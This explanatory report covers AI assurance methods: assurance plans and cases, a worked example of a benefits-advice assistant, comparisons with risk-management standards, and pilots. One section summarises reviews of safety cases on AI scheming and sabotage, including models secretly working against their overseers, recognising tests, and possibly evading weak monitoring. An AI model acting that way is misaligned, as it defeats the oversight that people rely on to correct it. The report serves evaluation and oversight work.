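Singapore's government and Google tested AI agents for about four months in a project launched in August 2025, including one that guided people through applications for social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) concludes that higher-risk actions may need a person's approval beforehand. For lower-risk actions, later review can be enough if people can reverse the outcome and those affected have a means of redress. The benefits agent could therefore send a request for documents and let staff review it later. Stopping a payment should need approval first, because repaying the money later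 would not reverse an eviction caused by the missed payment.

Many organisations closely limit their agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The paper also reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. That difference amounts to 960 extra reviews over 10,000 tasks, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would badly misjudge the staff required.

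### Reporting incidents

The Defense Department toolkit calls for organisations to set up a place to flag concerns, protect whistleblowers and give affected people a way to seek redress. Tradewind AI also lists logs of system failures and procedures for finding their root causes.

If a caseworker reports that the assistant is citing a repealed page, staff should delete the page, search the log for every claim that relied on it, and reopen those claims without waiting for appeals. They also have to find out why the nightly check missed the page. If the check flags only pages marked "repealed", and policy staff marked this one "replaced", it may have missed other pages marked the same way.

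Caseworkers should also report the wrong answers they catch, since these reveal faults before anyone is harmed. At 400 wrong answers a year, with caseworkers catching 96% of them, the agency should expect about 32 reports a month. If only five arrive, caseworkers are probably not reporting most of their catches, and the manager should find out whether the form takes too long or staff fear that she will count the reports against them.

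## Judging whether the evidence is enough

The benefits agency's board has to decide whether the test results justify launching the assistant. Staff can give the board an assurance plan, which records what they did and how they will keep the risks acceptable. They can also write an assurance case, which is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a stated claim about the system. The board could use both, but only the assurance case has to include an explanation of why the evidence is enough.

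### What an assurance plan shows

Robbins and colleagues divide the plan into 13 components under three headings.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | What the agency's board might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Process management (four components) | Activities, resources and dates; who does and approves each piece of work; what the organisation's AI policies require | The supplier tested the assistant, but nobody at the agency approved the tests |
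| System characterisation (three) | The problem, the system and its intended uses; needs and testable requirements, with reasons; the risk assessment | The estimate of eight wrongful refusals a year covers only the first offices |
| Life-cycle implementation (six) | The protocols for the period after launch | The manager must hire a second reader if caseworkers miss 25% of wrong answers |

Keeping all of this in one document is useful because the person accountable for assurance may change as a system moves from development into use. In MITRE's example of a government purchase, the office buying the system creates the plan with the supplier. Separate testers then assess the risks and mitigations listed in it, and a regulator decides whether to authorise deployment.

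Robbins and colleagues also want the process to end with a stated level of assurance for each of the system's functions. The board might learn that testers had checked answers about savings thoroughly but barely checked those about self-employment. It could then approve the assistant for only some questions.

The plan must include reasons for each requirement, but no component has to include an argument that the results justify a launch. A board member who reads that ten answers in 1,000 were wrong still has to judge whether that error rate is low enough to launch.

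### The 2025 defence framework

Safety engineers have long written such arguments down. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the practice to the British regulations that followed the Windscale nuclear accident in the late 1950s. European engineers have widely used safety cases (assurance cases about safety) for decades.

Kapusta and colleagues built their framework for the US Defense Department around this method. The framework also includes an assurance plan, but this plan sets out how the developers will construct a case for a single top-level claim. The claim is that, if people use the system as intended, it "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life.

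One reason to have a single claim is that defence specialists tend to work separately. Security testers may look for ordinary software weaknesses in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot without anyone checking whether a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. If they all have to support the same claim, somebody is more likely to notice that this check is missing.

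The work has three phases. In the first, *prepare for assurance*, the developers describe the system and the need for it, then break the top-level claim into smaller ones. They decide what evidence each claim requires and who will review and accept the case. Deciding this early makes it harder to lower the standard after disappointing results.

In the second phase, *establish assurance*, they assess the system, improve it and check that the improvements work, repeating these steps as needed. The phase ends only when the people named in the plan accept the case for the top-level claim.

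The third phase, *maintain assurance*, lasts as long as the system is in use. Staff monitor it, control changes and reassess it at regular intervals. Acceptance remains valid only while the system stays within its scope, does its job and poses acceptable risks, so the team may have to return to an earlier phase after an incident or a major change.

Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable level of performance or risk. They let organisations choose how to assess risk and run tests, and who does each job. They wanted their framework to work with existing standards and approvals so that teams could reuse evidence instead of repeating tests.

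As a result, two agencies could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same assistant, because one board would accept eight wrongful refusals a year and the other less than one. Under the framework, developers also set the criteria stakeholders use to express their confidence. A claimants' charity would therefore need a say in the first phase, since a finished case would already reflect someone else's view of how much evidence is enough. Kapusta and colleagues expect clearer requirements to get systems into use faster, but they report no trial of the framework and say it needs more detail before programmes can apply it.

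### A small case for the benefits assistant

The agency might start with this claim:

*While caseworkers in the first offices use the approved version of the assistant to look up rules, it will lead them to wrongly refuse fewer than 30 claimants a year.*

Without the assistant, caseworkers made 30 wrongful refusals a year, so an assistant that failed to meet this standard would be no improvement. A full case would also have to cover leaks, failures on the day rates change, and the effect on groups such as self-employed people.

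| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% of answers are materially wrong | Testers marked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found ten wrong |
| When an answer is wrong, caseworkers wrongly refuse fewer than 3.5% of claims | Caseworkers decided 600 practice claims with wrong answers and wrongly refused 12 |
| The assistant is no worse when caseworkers are busiest | Both tests included the week when the annual rates changed, and the results were similar to those in other weeks |
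| Staff will notice if the assistant or the checking gets worse | Staff plant wrong answers every month and ask the assistant the same 50 questions every morning |

The tests suggest that about 1% of answers are wrong and that 2% of those lead to a wrongful refusal, which gives the familiar figure of eight a year. The sub-claims use higher percentages to allow for the margin of error:

40,000 × 0.02 × 0.035 = 28.

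This is only just below 30, so the evidence supports a much weaker claim than the best estimate might suggest.

Suppose the adviser from the claimants' charity asks how the testers marked the answers. They compared each answer with the rule it cited. But a disabled claimant may qualify for a supplement described in a different rule, and an answer that leaves it out would have passed. The testers could not have found errors of this kind, so they have to mark the answers again before anyone can rely on the sub-claim. The objection doesn't show that more than 2% of answers are wrong.

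When they check the same 1,000 answers against the whole rulebook, they find five omissions, bringing the total to 15 wrong answers. The estimated error rate is now 1.5%, but given the margin of error it could be as high as about 2.5%, so the evidence no longer supports the sub-claim that fewer than 2% of answers are wrong.

The practice claims have the same fault, because testers built them from the mistakes they had caught. Five omissions in 1,000 answers would mean 200 a year. If caseworkers overlooked 30% of them and half of those led to a wrongful refusal, the agency would wrongly refuse another 30 people a year. That would bring the total to 38, more than if there were no assistant. Rewording the case wouldn't help, but the agency could show caseworkers a list of possible supplements before they refuse a claim, then repeat both tests.

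The adviser could have asked the same question after reading the assurance plan. The case makes the question easier to think of by putting the test beside the claim the test is supposed to support.

### How a case can mislead

People who write a case usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for support than for problems. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for improving the method, acknowledges this concern and recommends a systematic search for "defeaters", meaning doubts and objections. The case's writers would record these with their replies, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. They could also write a counter-case, which argues that the top-level claim is false. Someone at the agency assigned to argue that the assistant would cause more than 30 wrongful refusals would have had good reason to look for omissions.

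Authors can still choose objections they know how to answer. Outside reviewers are a better safeguard, but *Assurance 2.0* notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then the agency may have signed a contract and announced a launch date. Too much caution is also a problem, since it can lead to long cases full of unnecessary evidence and even to the rejection of good systems.

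Reviewers sometimes approve a case without examining it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for 30 years, and the independent adviser had endorsed their work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

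A more thorough review can find gaps before anything goes wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly work against the people overseeing it. The reviewers found important shortcomings, given how critical the decision was, but attributed them to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. They also worried that publishing criticism might discourage companies from sharing their safety cases.

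Some of these shortcomings may arise because AI researchers have adopted the form of a safety case without enough of the engineering practice behind it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes this criticism of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It uses lessons from established safety engineering to rework earlier sketches of a safety case about models that only appear to share their developers' aims.

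A neat argument can also look complete when a hazard is missing. If nobody had thought about omissions, every sub-claim in the agency's table would still have had evidence beside it. Authors can add a sub-claim that they searched for hazards thoroughly and support it by, for example, comparing lists from two independent teams. Reviewers then have something specific to challenge, but the evidence for this sub-claim will usually be weaker than a test result because nobody knows how many hazards there are to find.

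Cases have long been used and plausibly improve decisions, but the evidence that they do consists of examples and professional experience. The DeepMind review shows that a written argument can help outsiders find gaps, and Haddon-Cave's conclusion is an informed judgement about what a better case would have achieved. Neither compares boards that had a case with boards that had the same test results but no case.

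### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July, contains something close to an assurance case. In the section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), Anthropic supported its conclusion that the risk was low with eight claims, several divided into sub-claims. One claim was that severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely. Another was that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats was sufficient. Anthropic also listed limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

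In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this section for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

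These judgements are compatible, because a catastrophe of this kind requires several things to go wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a harmful aim, a 0.1% chance that it could carry it out, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is

0.5 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000.

The risk is low only because of the model's limited capabilities, since the evidence about its aims and the safeguards is no better than a coin toss. Someone who read only that the risk was "low" wouldn't know this. If a later model had a 50% chance of being able to carry out its aim, and nothing else changed, the risk would be 1 in 8. A company that relies on its models' limited capabilities therefore has to reconsider its conclusion each time it trains a more capable one.

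METR has reached similar split verdicts before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

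METR (2026) also used experience since release when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by the same model. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Such experience is useful evidence about a released model, but developers don't have it when they decide whether to release the next one.

Even a well-supported conclusion of low risk may leave out something important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive access to internal data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A board that asked only whether the present risk was acceptable would not learn that it might soon need to reassess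 that risk.

Some people doubt that claims of this kind are ready for formal review. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, would put more effort into producing evidence. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the conclusions, and competing companies could learn which safety measures work.

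Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, accept part of this argument. They say many of their recommendations depend on or would benefit from other measures, such as transparency rules that lead companies to make claims worth checking.

Cotra's objection applies more strongly to loss of control than to the benefits assistant. The agency can count wrong answers and wrongful refusals, so it can make claims that a test could disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and dividing that question into sub-claims doesn't give them one. But publishing the evidence would help in both cases. If the agency released its 1,000 marked answers, with claimants' details removed, the charity's adviser could look for missing supplements without asking how the testers had marked them.

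## How the process compares with risk-management standards

The benefits agency already manages risks such as fraud, fire and data leaks, and recognised standards exist for that work. If those standards suit AI well enough, the agency doesn't need a separate process for its assistant. Robbins and colleagues built their four steps on several of these standards, but they claim that AI assurance differs by covering a system's effectiveness as well as its safety, ranking risks according to the system's mission, and putting more weight on discovery.

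### Who uses each standard

ISO 31000, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. The 2018 edition is still current. ISO confirmed it in 2023 but has marked it for revision. Comments on a draft of the next edition closed in March 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute.

Two NIST guides deal with information security, mainly in US federal agencies. MITRE took the scales and matrix in its interview from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, revised in 2012), and its list of risk responses from *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39, 2011).

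Product makers use narrower standards. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, is for manufacturers of medical devices, including software that counts as one. It covers a device from the first idea to disposal, and ISO confirmed the 2019 edition in 2025. The final draft of a companion document, ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), follows the standard stage by stage to explain how to apply it to machine learning. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as one that stops a factory press when a sensor detects a hand too close. Robbins and colleagues modelled their assurance plan partly on functional safety plans.

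Three documents from 2023 are specific to AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for anyone who builds or uses AI. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the guidelines in ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets them.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is a law that will require providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to run a risk-management system throughout each product's life. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 9* includes no changes from the July 2026 amendments, but those amendments postponed the requirement. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI inside regulated products such as medical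 devices, it is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as one reason for the delay that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

If the benefits agency were in the EU, it would first have to find out whether its assistant counts as high-risk under the act. The act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for benefits. An assistant that only looks up rules for a caseworker might not count.

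### Where the steps line up

NIST's AI framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers a system's context and possible effects, Measure covers analysis and testing, and Manage covers priorities and responses. The table lists these functions and the other documents' stages beside MITRE's steps.

| MITRE | ISO 31000 | ISO 14971 | NIST AI framework | Article 9 |
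|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | Set scope, context and criteria; identify risks | Describe intended use and foreseeable misuse; identify hazards. Gap: needs unconnected with harm | Map | Identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Gap: other needs |
| Characterise and prioritise risks | Analyse risks; compare them with the criteria | Estimate risks; compare them with the criteria. Gap: ranking by mission | Map for likelihood and size; Manage for priorities | Estimate and evaluate risks, including those from misuse. Gap: ranking |
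| Evaluate risks | Gap: no separate testing stage | Gap: no separate testing stage, though makers check that controls work | Measure | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Manage risks | Treat risks; monitor and review | Control risks; judge what remains; collect information after production | Manage | Adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable; learn from monitoring after sale |
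| Gap: no step of its own | Setting criteria before the assessment | Judging all remaining risks together | Govern, which MITRE covers in the assurance plan | Judging all remaining risks together; considering children and other vulnerable groups |

The biggest difference is in testing. Under ISO 31000, comparing a risk with the criteria can lead to a decision to analyse it further, and the agency could run its tests at that point. A team following the standard could therefore test the assistant as thoroughly as MITRE recommends, or decide that the experts' guesses were good enough. Article 9 gives providers less choice, because they must test a system before it goes on the market or into service, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" they have already defined.

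MITRE's steps also have gaps. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its risk criteria at the start of the assessment and may revise them later. In MITRE's interview, however, the owner states a tolerance only after seeing the level of risk.

ISO 14971 and Article 9 also require a judgement on all the residual risks together. Robbins and colleagues want teams to measure residual risk again once controls are in place, but they don't list this overall judgement as a separate task. Suppose the agency's manager accepts up to one wrongful refusal a year from each hazard, and ten hazards each cause an average of 0.8 a year. Every hazard is within her limit, but the agency wrongly refuses an average of eight claimants a year.

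### One word, two activities

"Evaluate" has two meanings in the table. In ISO 31000 and ISO 14971, risk evaluation means comparing the results of an analysis with the criteria to decide whether to act. The agency could do this in a minute by noting that eight wrongful refusals a year exceed the manager's limit of one. In MITRE's process, evaluating a risk mostly means measuring it, which could take weeks of tests. Much of what ISO 31000 calls evaluation happens earlier in MITRE's process, when the owner compares each rating with a tolerance.

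This difference could easily cause a dispute. Suppose the agency's contract requires the supplier to "evaluate all risks" before delivery. A supplier used to ISO 31000 might estimate from experience that 1% of answers are wrong, note that the contract allows 2%, and send a one-page comparison, when the agency expected test results. The contract would be safer if it described the work, for instance by requiring testers to mark 1,000 randomly chosen answers and report how many are wrong.

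"Risk" also has two meanings. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. If the agency doesn't know whether the assistant will make decisions 10% or 30% faster, that uncertainty is a risk under this definition, even though either result would be welcome. ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is close to how MITRE uses the word. ISO's draft guidance for medical devices warns about this difference because ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO's standard on AI terminology both use the definition based on objectives. A hospital that followed ISO/IEC 23894 for its office software and ISO 14971 for its scanners would have to keep the two kinds of risk separate in its records.

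The definition also affects which responses are available. ISO 31000 includes taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity as a possible response. For example, the agency might let caseworkers spend less time checking answers about small payments so that families waiting for rent money get a decision sooner. Robbins and colleagues list only avoiding, sharing, transferring and mitigating a risk. A team using MITRE's process could make the same choice but would have to describe the time saved as a reason for accepting a risk.

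### Does MITRE's process cover more than the standards?

Robbins and colleagues call attention to effectiveness a "unique feature" of AI assurance. MITRE's hospital robot shows how far this is true. The team worried most that the robot would misidentify a patient or get lost. Misidentifying a patient could lead to the wrong treatment, so any safety standard for medical devices would cover it. But if getting lost only wasted ten minutes of a nurse's time and happened 300 times a year, the hospital would lose 50 hours of nursing without any patient being hurt, which is a problem of effectiveness rather than safety.

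According to the Johner Institute, which advises device makers, ISO 14971 counts an effect as harm only if it hurts people's health or damages property or the environment. The lost hours don't fit this definition, and the standard expressly excludes business risk. A manufacturer following only ISO 14971 could leave out the lost hours, but a team using MITRE's process would have to consider them. The claim therefore holds for ISO 14971, with two qualifications.

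Harm often comes at the end of a chain of events, as the Johner Institute points out. If the robot got lost and its delay meant that a nurse noticed a patient's falling blood pressure too late, getting lost would be a safety problem as well. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to weigh the remaining risks against the expected clinical benefits. A robot that rarely reaches its patients provides little benefit, so its ineffectiveness would count against it in that comparison.

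ISO 31000 already covers effectiveness, because it defines risk in terms of objectives. If one of the hospital's objectives is to give nurses more time with patients, anything that might waste 50 hours of their time is a risk. The UK government's AI toolkit similarly defines a risk as a possible future event that affects an organisation's objectives. Robbins and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe attention to effectiveness as unique, and the claim is odd because they name ISO 31000 as one of the standards behind their process.

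Article 9 falls in between. Providers must manage only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, but they must also test that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose. A provider might therefore find during testing that the robot kept getting lost, but would not have to treat the wasted time as a risk.

Robbins and colleagues also call the emphasis on mission needs a "critical point" of difference from "more conventional risk management". This difference holds for ISO 14971, under which a manufacturer judges a risk by the harm it could do. But under ISO 31000, an organisation should set criteria that reflect its values, objectives and resources, and decide how much risk to take relative to those objectives. NIST's severity scale, which MITRE adopted, also accounts for an organisation's primary functions, so the mission affected the ratings before MITRE added anything.

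Ranking risks by mission can put an organisation's losses above harm to people. A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 can't rank a patient's injury below a delay to the hospital's schedule, because a delay alone isn't a harm under that standard. Under ISO 31000, organisations should consider their legal obligations and stakeholders' views when they set criteria, which partly guards against such rankings. At the benefits agency, those obligations include paying claimants what the law entitles them to, whatever the manager considers most urgent.

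The claim about discovery is harder to settle because it concerns emphasis. ISO 31000 already tells organisations to find risks whether or not they control the source, to look for signs of emerging risks, and to consider the limits of their knowledge and the biases of those involved. But this advice takes up about a page and doesn't explain how to interview anyone or analyse a system. Readers have to turn to another standard for methods, ISO/IEC 31010, which helps organisations choose techniques, as Kapusta and colleagues explain.

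ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider intended use, foreseeable misuse and any characteristic of the device that could affect safety. They must also collect information after production, so the search for risks continues after launch. The companion on machine learning adds a long set of questions for finding hazards. Device makers therefore already have something similar to MITRE's interview, but focused on safety. It might not prompt them to ask whether patients would accept a robot, which MITRE's team treated as an assurance need.

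MITRE's practical contribution is an interview script and a chart of possible needs for organisations outside medicine. Robbins and colleagues don't compare the script and chart with a well-run ISO 31000 assessment, so it is unclear whether the tools uncover more.

### What a certificate does not show

A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have an AI policy, make people responsible for the work, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. To certify the organisation, outside auditors check whether these arrangements exist and whether staff follow them. They look at examples of the organisation's work, but they don't measure how well each of its products performs.

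Suppose the agency's supplier has such a certificate, and its procedure is to release a new version only if at least 95% of answers are correct. The latest version scores 96%. Staff record the result, a manager signs it off, and the auditors find that everyone followed the procedure. But the agency had planned for an error rate of 1%. At 4%, it would receive 1,600 wrong answers a year instead of 400. Even if caseworkers missed only 4% of them, and half of those led to a wrongful refusal, the agency would wrongly refuse 32 claimants a year, compared with 30 before it used the assistant.

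The certificate would be accurate, and the supplier would have done nothing improper by choosing a pass mark for customers in general. The auditors also had no reason to examine the agency's rulebook or watch its caseworkers, although both affect how many claimants lose money. The agency should therefore ask for the pass mark, the test results for the version it is buying, and the list of products and offices the certificate covers.

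A certificate still provides information that a test can't. If the agency marks 1,000 answers itself, it learns about one version on one date, but not whether the supplier will test the next version, keep a record of changes or have somebody available to handle complaints. A well-run management system makes these things more likely. A small supplier without a certificate might also do them all, so the agency shouldn't treat a missing certificate as evidence of a bad product.

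Buyers can't ask for a certificate under ISO 31000, because it consists of guidelines that nobody can be certified against. ISO 14971 concerns individual devices, and manufacturers can apply it without a quality-management system, although many combine the two. It requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. A statement that a device "complies with ISO 14971" therefore means that the manufacturer judged the device's risks acceptable by its own criteria, and a buyer still has to find out what those criteria were.

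EU law also has separate requirements for the organisation and the product. Article 9 of the AI Act applies to each high-risk system, while another article requires the system's provider to have a quality-management system. A company with excellent internal procedures would still have to show that the risks of each high-risk system it sold were acceptable.

### A process for AI, or guidance on existing ones

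Medicine has so far done without a separate process for AI. In 2022 the US standards body AAMI published a report on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to AAMI, this was the first AI guidance that the US medical regulator had recognised at that level. AAMI and the British Standards Institution turned the report into BS/AAMI 34971 in 2023. ISO published an international version, *Medical devices* (2026), in June 2026.

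This guidance keeps the stages of ISO 14971 and explains what machine learning changes at each one. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls this the right choice because manufacturers can use the guidance within their existing systems. The draft of the European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), confirms that the guidance does not alter the requirements of ISO 14971.

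The guidance adds an annex with a 15-row table of hazards, including users trusting a device too much, and the events, harms and possible controls that go with them. Another annex describes six levels of autonomy, from a device that only supports a person's manual work to one that acts alone and keeps learning. The guidance also distinguishes between improving a device's basic concept, retraining its model on new data and letting it learn continuously, since each can bring different risks.

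Keeping one process also avoids duplicated work. A manufacturer with separate processes for safety and AI might list "the clinician accepts a wrong result" in both, give it two severity ratings and make two people responsible for it. Each might assume the other was dealing with it. The UK government likewise designed its toolkit to fit the risk process in the Orange Book, its guide for public bodies, and lets teams record AI risks in their existing register.

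The EU is moving in the same direction. Article 9 of the AI Act lets providers combine its requirements with the risk procedures they must follow under other EU law. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. It goes further for machinery, moving it out of the full high-risk regime and requiring the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law instead.

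People who favour a process specific to AI can argue that existing standards aren't always applied. Kapusta and colleagues write that the existing literature on risk is "often ignored for AI systems", that much of it doesn't suit risks that cause no direct physical harm, and that it is unclear how all the recommended processes should fit into defence projects. A team building an assistant for caseworkers may never have heard of ISO 14971 and would find little in it about unpaid benefits. A short process labelled "AI assurance" at least gives such a team somewhere to start.

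This is a good reason to publish a clear introduction, but weaker evidence that a new process is needed. Kapusta and colleagues leave many details open so that teams can use the existing standards. And if developers ignore established standards because the work is slow or nobody requires it, they may ignore a new process for the same reasons.

A stronger argument is that ISO's 2026 medical guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it wouldn't apply to a version of the agency's assistant that answered doctors' questions about treatment. NSF criticises this boundary as unclear, because these models also learn from training data, which is how the guidance describes machine learning. For example, a manufacturer that used a language model only to sort scan reports into "urgent" and "not urgent" would have to decide for itself whether the guidance applied, and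 justify the decision in its records.

NSF also explains that the guidance works best for devices with a limited range of outputs and a correct answer to compare them with. A scan either shows a fracture or it doesn't, whereas two doctors could write different but equally good summaries of the same patient's history. Even for simpler devices, the guidance lists problems such as choosing a sample size or deciding how much a model's performance may drift, without developing ways to solve them.

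Most of these gaps are in methods, however, and MITRE's four steps don't fill them either. Robbins and colleagues tell teams to test a system with its users but don't say how many practice claims the test needs. A device maker could add better tests for language models to the ISO 14971 process without changing its stages. Similarly, the benefits agency could use MITRE's interview to identify risks under ISO 31000, then run MITRE's tests when it decided a risk needed further analysis.

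The case for a separate process is strongest where the existing one defines harm too narrowly. If the agency relied on a standard that counted only injuries and damage to property, it could follow every stage correctly and never record a family's lost rent. It could widen the definition, but a supplier certified or approved under the old one might object to the extra work. The agency would then need to put the wider definition in its contract.

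## What pilots show about whether the methods work

The benefits agency will spend staff time and money whether it follows MITRE's process or adds to a standard it already uses, so it needs some idea of what it will get in return. A pilot could show that a method is usable by its intended users with the time and skills they have, that it finds real problems, or that it leaves systems better than they would otherwise have been.

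A method can be usable and find problems without improving anything. Suppose the agency completes MITRE's interview in two sessions and discovers that it can't trace which claims a wrong answer affected. Claimants are no better off if nobody then pays for a log, and the interview made no difference to them if the supplier was going to add one in the next version anyway. Kim and colleagues use "effectiveness" for both finding problems and improving systems, which makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

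### MITRE's hospital robot and four other pilots

Robbins and colleagues tried their process on five systems in MITRE's own laboratory: a policy search tool, a tool that recommends courses of action, an augmented-reality microscope, a biometric system and the hospital robot. They call these investigations lightweight and rapid and describe only the robot in detail.

The team assessed the robot, a prototype, while building it. A clinician gives the robot a task, and it travels to the patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical records. The team judged many of the risks unimportant but was particularly concerned that the robot would measure the wrong patient or get lost. Measuring the wrong patient would put readings in someone else's record, and the team expected the robot to get lost often. Tests supported both judgements.

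The team then redesigned the software so that the robot could misidentify a patient only if several unlikely, independent failures occurred together. They also added a separate positioning system, essentially an indoor GPS, to check the robot's own estimate of its position.

The protection against misidentification depends on the checks failing independently. If a nurse has swapped two patients' beds without updating the records, every check that relies on those records will fail together. Robbins and colleagues don't describe the individual checks, so readers can't judge how well the system would handle such a mistake.

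In the second round, the team listed 58 risks of the completed robot. The added parts could fail in new ways, but the team had planned for them to fail without causing harm. The team tested the robot's software offline and in simulation, then tested the robot itself, including with human participants. They concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, though improving some components could make harmful failures less likely. Robbins and colleagues don't report how many tests they ran, how often the robot failed or what failure rate they would have accepted, so outsiders can't check the team's conclusion.

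The team never used its post-deployment protocols. Under its plan for managing changes, for example, staff would have reviewed each change, run automatic tests and possibly evaluated the robot further before installing an update.

Robbins and colleagues drew five lessons from the pilots:

- Teams should state the scope of the work clearly. Some issues belong to ordinary systems assurance and need other tools, such as compliance with Section 508, the US law on making federal technology accessible to disabled people. Teams should also assess the whole system, so that they notice if one faulty part makes it fail abruptly.
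- Needs and harms don't match one to one, so a control that blocks one route to a harm may leave another open.
- Investigators can stop after any step and still have something useful.
- The process requires a lot of communication between stakeholders, developers and AI specialists.
- Some problems have no ready-made measure. MITRE is building a searchable collection of metrics, data sets and tools, but it is unlikely to contain a test for every concern, such as whether designers have captured specialists' knowledge properly.

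Most of these lessons are about how to carry out the process, but the robot pilot also shows that a team can use it to find hazards and change a design in response. The pilot is weaker evidence that the team needed this particular process, because anyone designing a hospital robot would probably worry about it mixing up patients or getting lost.

### The Carnegie Mellon trial

Kim and colleagues designed their framework for assessors from outside the organisation, who interview people involved with a system and collect its data, code and documents. The assessors then grade the system using a maturity matrix, a table that describes better and worse practice at each stage of a system's life. They give each item one grade for the process people followed and another for the outcome. One item is whether the team considered alternatives to AI.

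| Grade for process | What the team did | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Considered neither the existing approach nor simpler options | Bought the assistant because a neighbouring agency had one |
| Basic | Considered the existing approach as a baseline | Estimated how many claimants caseworkers wrongly refuse without the assistant |
| Intermediate | Also considered some simple options without AI, in limited depth | Asked whether a better index to the rulebook would help |
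| Industry-leading | Explored enough of these options in great depth | Gave caseworkers a better index and counted their mistakes |

The agency could do all of this and still choose an assistant no better than the index, in which case it would get a high grade for process and a low one for outcome.

Assessors use the grades to give the whole system one of four ratings: inadequate access to evaluate it, failure to meet baseline expectations, compliance with the baseline but no evidence of best practice, or compliance with best practice. The rating for inadequate access is sensible because a supplier shouldn't be able to pass by withholding its test results.

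Two of the researchers applied the framework to two systems. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. The researchers interviewed four employees, used what they learned to write the maturity matrix, and then added questions to the interview where the matrix exposed gaps. The second system, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing. They interviewed seven people about it, including three who would use it. These interviews took one to two hours each, or seven to 14 hours in total, before any analysis.

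The researchers heard that managers at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team hadn't consulted the intended users enough at the start, and its designer said they ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted concrete information about the model's later effects but had no way to get it.

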